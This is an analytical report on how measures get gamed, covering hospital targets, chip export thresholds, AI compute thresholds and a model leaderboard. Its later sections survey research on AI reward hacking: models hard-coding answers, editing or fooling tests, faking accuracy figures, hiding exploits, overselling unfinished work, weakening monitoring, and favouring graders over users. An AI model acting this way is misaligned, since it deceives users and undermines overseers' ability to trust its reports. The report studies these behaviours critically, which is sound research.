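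Gubb's argument is about teamwork and staff culture, which waiting times don't measure. English waits could have fallen faster than Scottish ones while teamwork got worse, so Propper's results don't refute him. But they do show that pressure from above had a substantial effect, and a critic has to weigh the harm to staff culture against the benefit to many thousands of people who no longer waited a year for an operation.

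Two months after this exchange, a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, gave the critics a strong example. Civitas' *Target failed?* (2009) endorsed an article by the journalist Nigel Hawkes, who complained that the NHS responded to every such failure by treating it as a freak event, blaming the managers and setting new targets. Policy@Manchester (2009), a University of Manchester blog, gave the supporters' reply that every hospital in England had the same target and most had still provided good care. The target therefore didn't make terrible care inevitable, but it may still have made such a failure more likely in a hospital that was already badly run.

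Some criticism of targets has come from people who have worked within the system. Hamblin co-wrote the ambulance study with Bevan and later worked for New Zealand's health quality commission. After researchers found gaming of that country's emergency-department target, Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, argued that tight targets reflect a lack of trust in professionals and may have made it worse. They suggest that patients, local hospitals and central agencies should agree on local ways to pursue broad national goals. Scotland's policy in the early 2000s was similar in some ways, relying on networks led by professionals and putting little pressure on managers over waiting times. Scotland's performance on waiting times fell behind England's, so anyone who proposes a system based more on trust needs to explain what would make hospitals act when they are doing badly.

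## How AI companies meet or avoid the measures applied to them

To improve its figures, an ambulance trust had to change its records or how it sent out vehicles. Companies that make AI chips and models can also redesign the product to fall on the convenient side of a regulatory threshold. Governments set these thresholds for chip exports and model training, while customers often judge models by public rankings. There is good evidence that companies have gamed the chip thresholds and the rankings, but gaming of the training thresholds is so far mostly a prediction.

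### Chip limits and the chips made to fit them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, in a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). When it revised the rule, BIS (2023) said it had imposed the restrictions out of concern that China wanted such chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

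A chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second, given in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This rate matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

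Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip's transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400. It later adapted the newer H100 in the same way. The resulting H800 had more than three times the rule's processing threshold, but its slower links kept it outside the rule. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

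CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia "legally developed" chips below the thresholds so that it could still sell to China. On this view, companies may sell anything below an exact limit, and BIS could have restricted processing power alone if it had wanted to stop the A800. *Wafer Wars*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, calls the transfer-rate limit a loophole. BIS concluded that the new chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

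Both descriptions are right. Nvidia broke no rule and made no false statement. But without the trigger, it would have had no reason to slow the links for one country's customers, and the change barely reduced the training capability that BIS wanted to limit. This counts as gaming under the test used earlier for hospitals and coding agents. Whoever chose a trigger that a company could avoid so easily was also largely to blame.

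In October 2023 BIS stopped using transfer rate as a criterion and added performance density, a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) and Export Compliance Daily give the new limits for chips going to China.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
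|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |

The density limit deals with a form of gaming that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted, in which a company sells several small chips, each under the performance limit, for the buyer to link together. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. If Nvidia sold it as two half-sized chips, each would have a performance of 2,496 and the same density, and would still need a licence. Quarter-sized chips, at 1,248 each, would not need one, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many. A designer could instead lower the density by using more silicon for the same performance, but that costs money.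 The notification rule lets BIS see what companies are selling just below the main limits.

The new triggers covered the A800, the H800 and, as DIGITIMES reported, the RTX 4090, a card sold mainly for video games. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so that it fell just outside every row of the table. It had fast memory, which is especially useful for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

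The policy has since loosened. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of two much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. Under a rule issued that January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) considers licence applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Most other applications for advanced chips still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced*, 2026).

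Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a performance of 15,832 and the MI325X 20,800, which is 99% of the limit. AMD's chip came before the rule, so it was not designed to fit the limit, and BIS names it as an example of what the rule is meant to cover. The rule also makes it harder to repeat what was done with the A800. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the rule applies only to chips already on sale in the United States on January 13, 2026, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new one.

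### Triggers based on training compute and revenue

Laws on AI models often set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on the provider of such a model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of training text. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

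California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, to use the same two figures. Illinois' SB 315 also uses compute and revenue thresholds.

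Compute thresholds are crude measures of danger, and the European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Defenders of the thresholds usually argue that they are practical, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Tests of dangerous capabilities come later, and developers can game those too.

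The simplest way to lower a compute count would be to split the training into separate runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, calls it finished, and then trains it with another 6 × 10²⁴ under a new name. Each run is below the EU trigger, though the final model has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU anticipated this by counting compute cumulatively, and California by including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

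Dividing the work between companies is harder to deal with. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a second company could add 9 × 10²⁴ without becoming a provider. Several nominally separate companies could each add a little less than a third in turn, and all avoid becoming providers unless a regulator treated them as one company.

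Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and the smaller model's operation count depends on which steps are included. Suppose training the large model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, generating the training text takes another 10²⁴, and training the small model takes 4 × 10²⁴. The small model's count is 5 × 10²⁴ if it includes generating the text, as the EU Act's recitals do. Including the large model's training as well makes the count seven times as high. A company that released only the small model might therefore avoid the European threshold. California's law wouldn't apply to either model, because both are below 10²⁶ operations. If the large model exceeded that threshold, the law would cover its developer even if the company released only the small model.

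A company could also shift more of the computation from training to when the model is used, for example by having the model reason for longer, or write a hundred answers and choose the best one. This can make the system much more capable without adding to the count of training compute.

The revenue trigger also has gaps. A new company with billions in investment but almost no sales falls below the $500 million limit without trying to avoid it, and a company that passes the limit in February doesn't have to meet the heavier duties until the next year. Moving a laboratory into a subsidiary wouldn't get a company under the limit in California, because affiliates' revenue counts.

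The European law gives officials more discretion to depart from its compute threshold than California's does. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. California requires a state department to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

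### When a lower count is drift

A company can fall below a rule's trigger, or move towards it, for reasons unrelated to the rule. This is drift, and GPT-5 is an example. Each earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the post-training that follows. New methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as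 GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic was ahead of it in coding.

None of these reasons depends on where any law sets its threshold, so OpenAI would probably have made the same choice without such a law. However, Epoch AI was reasoning from outside the company, and its figures are rough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar account, but its source is an Epoch AI analyst.

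The law can still fail to serve its purpose. If a tenfold saving applied generally, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations could be matched with about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold. The count also leaves out much of the effort that goes into a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

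A regulator who mistakes drift for gaming will look for someone to blame when the threshold just needs updating. One way to tell them apart is to check whether developers not covered by the law made the same change. Another is to change the threshold and see whether companies adjust to it, as Japan's carmakers did when the weight steps changed.

### The dispute over a public ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into scores. If two models score *A* and *B*, the first should win with probability

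1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The ranking is meant to show which models serve people best, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the clearest case of gaming. Meta customised an experimental version of its Maverick model to please voters in a ranking, where it reached second place. It fell to fifth when the ranking's operator adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The version that people could download did far worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it 32nd.

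In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operator criticised Meta for not making the customisation clear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found 27 unnamed variants from Meta on the main ranking between January and March 2025, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The operator didn't require companies to publish the scores of variants they didn't release. A company could therefore test many variants and release the one that scored best, whose score would tend to be too high because the scores are noisy.

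To show that noise alone could change a model's rank, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them.

The operator replied in Arena's *Our Response* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, as expected. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. It rejected a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated that the advantage after 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points and disappears as new votes arrive.

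The overlap doesn't refute the researchers, since a company that picks its top score benefits from this kind of error. But the operator is probably right that luck gives only a modest advantage. The margins on the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average, enough to raise its predicted chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to 53%. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since another passage gives a gain of only about 50 points from 20 variants.

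Any larger gain would have to come mostly from real differences between variants. The operator considers these differences a benefit because the ranking then helps companies find their best models. That is true if voters prefer a variant because it is more useful. But if they prefer it for its longer, more cheerful answers, new votes will confirm its high score even though it was selected for style over usefulness. The operator's estimate includes the gain from luck but not the gain from tailoring a variant to voters' taste in style, as happened with Llama 4.

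Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the ranking's data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The ranking's operator objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment shows that training for the ranking's style of question could help a model, but not that Google or OpenAI did it.

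Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking. The operator now earns money from companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) reported that sales of its paid evaluations, which began in September 2025, had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December.

Some of the rules have changed. LMArena's September 2025 policy marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which removes much of the luck from the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, a rule that would have caught Meta's substitution. If the two models differ, the operator removes the model until it can be tested again.

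Small differences in rank between language models deserve little trust. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first.

The operator has not adopted the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the unpublished scores would help people judge how well companies build useful models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows companies to test several variants privately if the system has capacity, so a company can test thirty, release its favourite and not disclose the rest.

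## How AI systems learn to game their scores, and how often they do

Reinforcement learning selects for high scores thousands of times, and nobody looks at most of the results. Each selection is similar to a company testing thirty variants of a model and releasing the highest scorer.

### A model with two strategies

Suppose an AI system can approach a programming task honestly or take a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into the code. At the start of training it takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. The shortcut earns 0.9 on average. Honest work earns only 0.05, because the task is hard. Suppose also that each training update multiplies the odds of the shortcut (shortcut attempts per honest attempt) as follows:

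new odds = old odds × e^(0.9 − 0.05)

The odds of taking the shortcut start at 1 to 99, and it makes up half of all attempts once they reach 1 to 1. That takes log 99 / 0.85, or about 5.4 updates. If the task is easier and honest work earns 0.8, the difference in the exponent is only 0.1, and it takes about 46 updates.

| Updates | Shortcut's share if honest work earns 0.05 | Shortcut's share if honest work earns 0.8 |
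|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 2% |
| 10 | 98% | 3% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 60% |

This suggests why hard tasks lead to more gaming and why imperfect checking works better on easy tasks. Suppose the developer catches half of the shortcuts and scores them zero, so that the shortcut earns 0.45 on average. On the easier task, the shortcut now earns less than honest work and dies out. On the hard task, it still takes over, in about 11.5 updates instead of 5.4, and the developer would have to catch more than 94% of the shortcuts to stop it.

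The model leaves out several factors. Training can only reinforce a shortcut that the system has tried, and a batch of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a shortcut that occurs 1% of the time. Early growth therefore depends on luck, and a rare enough shortcut may never spread. Honest work also tends to improve with practice, which narrows its gap with the shortcut, unless the shortcut becomes so common first that few honest attempts remain to learn from. The shortcut's starting share also varies with the system's earlier training and its instructions.

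The model also treats each task separately, whereas a real system learns from many tasks at once. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, then had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce gaming. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry gaming over from one problem to another. When they instead trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Two systems with the same rewards can therefore game them at very different rates.

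### A quirk in a reward model

An AI system can take a shortcut to a high score only if the scoring has a flaw. When a reward model supplies the score, the flaw can be an unintended preference, like the one behind ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the cause.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both words became much more common. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions of goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

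The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward was higher for the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit spread further when model outputs were reused for training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding tool to avoid the subject.

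The company was investigating itself, and it doesn't estimate how much of the growth came from the reward rather than the reused outputs. The comparison of paired outputs is still good evidence that the reward favoured the habit. Goblins are harmless and easy to count. A reward model that slightly favoured confident answers could reinforce that habit in the same way, and people would probably take longer to notice.

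### Tests that a model can pass without solving the task

The flaw in an automatic test is usually something it doesn't check. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that subverted tests during training and often wrote out the plan in their chain of thought. In one example reproduced by Rogero, a model was running out of time on a task that required a simulation. It worked out that the tests only called the main program and checked what it returned, so it planned to report success on empty input without simulating anything. In another, a model considered changing a verification function to always return true.

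When developers block one exploit, an AI system is still rewarded for finding another. Rogero reports that when the Qwen models' developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

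### Rates when instructions forbid gaming

In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published rates of reward hacking under several versions of the instructions. Rogero reproduces these rates.

| Added to the instructions | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only approaches that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
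| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts. With so few, a true rate of 80% could easily produce anything from 60% to 95%, so the differences between the rows mean little. Still, none of the added sentences brought the rate near zero.

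Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that instructions can matter much more. They used 103 programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. Each task had one version with a single wrong expected value and another with tests that contradicted each other. In one task, a function should count two numbers in a given range, but the altered test expects three. The researchers told eight models to follow the written description and leave the tests alone. They counted every pass as cheating because the tests contradict the description.

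GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs with a single wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with a single wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, while others obeyed it only in form. In one solution, GPT-5 replaced a piece of text with an object that counted as equal to any text. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted the calls to a function and gave a different answer on the second call.

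On the puzzles with contradictory tests, changing the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test. On the software repairs, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The rate fell further, to 9%, when the model was given a way to flag the task for a human and quit. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

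These instructions gave the model something else to do, whereas METR's only told it what to avoid or why the work mattered. That may explain the different results, although the tasks differed too. People writing instructions can easily try giving the model an alternative.

ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, so a user whose tests are correct should expect less cheating than on the benchmark. Some passes may be honest misunderstandings. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified following a wrong test by saying this kept the program compatible with older code, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or real confusion.

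### Rates when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts when they could do the work properly. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. Each of 13 models attempted ten six-step examples from each of four task families, plus 35 longer chains of linked tasks. Software searched the record of every command for six kinds of exploit, such as changing the evaluation code, inventing intermediate results or reading the grader's files.

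The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These figures depend on what counts as an exploit. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It found a folder containing the correct answers, already worked out, and copied them. Thaman counts this as an exploit, but the instructions hadn't mentioned the folder, and a competent contractor might well have used an index found beside the data. A much clearer case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response to a task that required it to train and evaluate a small model. It found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

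Thaman reports exploit rates of 0.4% and 0.5% for some families, which seem too low for the sample size. Ten examples of six steps give 60 observations per model in each family, so a single exploit would be a rate of 1.7%, or about 1% if all 35 chains belonged to that family. The large differences between models are safer to rely on than the small ones.

Thaman also made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, without changing the opportunities to cheat. Exploits became more common for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a rise as small as the latter in a single model could be due to chance. In the two-strategy model, the shortcut also becomes more common when honest work earns less and the shortcut earns the same.

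Thaman then hardened the environments to reduce the reward from shortcuts, by protecting the grader's files, restricting which other files the agent could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most of the exploits weren't needed to finish the work. However, the software can only detect the kinds of exploit that Thaman anticipated, so it may have missed some of the remaining gaming.

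DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same model, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. This is strong evidence that R1-Zero's training as a whole led to more exploits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

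A rate of zero on one benchmark may not hold on another. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a different benchmark.

### When gaming changes the measurement of ability

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests.

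| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out, which seems fairer, removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Measuring what a model can do therefore requires preventing gaming during the test, because no way of counting the attempts afterwards recovers the missing information.

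OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of the review.

### Rates in ordinary use

All of these figures come from tests. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Transluce looked for agents that made their work sound more complete or better tested than it was ("overselling") and agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission ("monitor evasion"). The paper reports how often each behaviour was severe, meaning blatant or seriously harmful.

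| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned design. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions returned empty answers. The agent recorded specific choices for the user anyway and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

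An AI model judged the sessions using detailed written criteria, and a second model challenged every verdict of severe misconduct. Transluce designed the process to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct, so it may have missed some real cases. The large difference between the two sources could come from their users, tasks or models. Transluce warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions.

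These behaviours differ slightly from gaming a test. Ordinary use often has no score, only a user who decides whether the work is finished, and overselling satisfies the user without finishing the work. A rate of 2% is low compared with the benchmark figures, but a company that runs 10,000 such sessions a month would have about 180 with severe overselling.

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, has begun to publish reward hacking rates for many models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests for the behavior in 25 scenarios. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap of about 60 points between the lowest and highest rates is too large to be luck within the same scenarios. But 25 scenarios is a small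 sample, and a different set could change the order, especially near the top.

Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, has a conflict of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker ranks, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's models did badly on reward hacking, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

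### Whether abler models game more

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game their scores more. Rogero notes that an audit by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while tests on another benchmark, SpecBench, found that they game less. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed more, but that newer Claude models gamed less than an older one.

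Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Greater ability can help a model score higher both through honest work and through shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, honest work never passes, so extra ability can raise a model's score only by helping it find a shortcut. When a task has an honest solution, a more capable model may be able to find it, and the shortcut then brings little or no extra reward for training to reinforce.

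Studies differ on whether harder tasks draw more gaming. Thaman's harder tasks drew more exploits, but Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original had been easier. Difficulty couldn't reduce the chance of passing those impossible tasks honestly, which was already zero. It could make cheating more laborious, though, because a model may have to understand a large program before it can fool the tests. Both results make sense if gaming depends on how much more a shortcut scores than honest work, after allowing for the effort of finding it. In that case, harder tasks draw more gaming only when the shortcut stays easy.

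How often a model games its score depends on its training as well as its ability. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Researchers can therefore learn little about ability by comparing models from different companies unless they also account for how each company trained them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases were discovered after the fact in leading commercial systems, where controlled experiments are impractical. They converted a set of small grid worlds into text so that researchers can test different language models on the same simple problems.

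Gaming can also be hard to detect. OpenAI reports that its models became better at exploiting flaws as they became more capable, and that some of their exploits are hard for people to spot. A lower measured rate can therefore mean less gaming or less visible gaming. This is one reason to compare detection methods, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three. Findings differ less on the kind of gaming than on the amount: more capable models use more elaborate exploits.

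### Favouring the grader over the user

Training on many tasks can reinforce a general strategy of working out what the grader will check and supplying it. Unlike a particular shortcut, this strategy can score well on almost any task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The boat agent wasn't a reward-seeker in this sense because it had no representation of a grader.

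Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer act alike whenever the grader and developer agree. To make the two disagree, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise of honesty to their supervisor or break it to finish. The difference in their behavior shows how much the model's belief about the grader matters.

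They used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training, with about 300 attempts behind each figure.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
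|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it learned anything from the documents. The larger change was the drop to 9% when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward.

Later versions of the model might simply learn more from any document. To check this, the researchers used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones. When the documents instead contrasted users' preferences with developers', with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little between versions. This makes a general increase in learning a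 less likely explanation, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

Training a model to game tests had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version trained in reward hacking. This links exploiting tests to a more general tendency to follow the grader.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, and OpenAI never released them in that form, so the figures don't show how the public model behaved. The figures also come from a single line of models. Still, the change happened during ordinary training for ability, without anyone intending to teach it.

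If reward-seeking is common, more training on the same tasks may not remove it. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise. Safety evaluations have graders too, and Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model may score highly on them and still behave badly where it predicts nobody is grading.

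## Choosing between fixed rules, discretion and unannounced checks

Whoever sets a measure has to decide how precise its definition should be, how much to tell those being measured about it beforehand, and how much should depend on the result. Each choice affects how easily they can game the measure.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because someone must work out the right limit in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each driver has to guess what it requires and a court has to decide afterwards. Suppose a rule costs £100,000 to write and £10 per case to apply, while a standard costs £10,000 to write and £100 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 1,000 cases.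 Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Gaming adds a cost to the rule. An actor who knows exactly where a limit lies can stay just outside it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. If gaming did an average of £100 of harm per case, the rule in this example would never be cheaper than the standard. A standard gives actors no exact limit to aim at. The legal scholar David Weisbach has argued that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules for this reason, according to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018).

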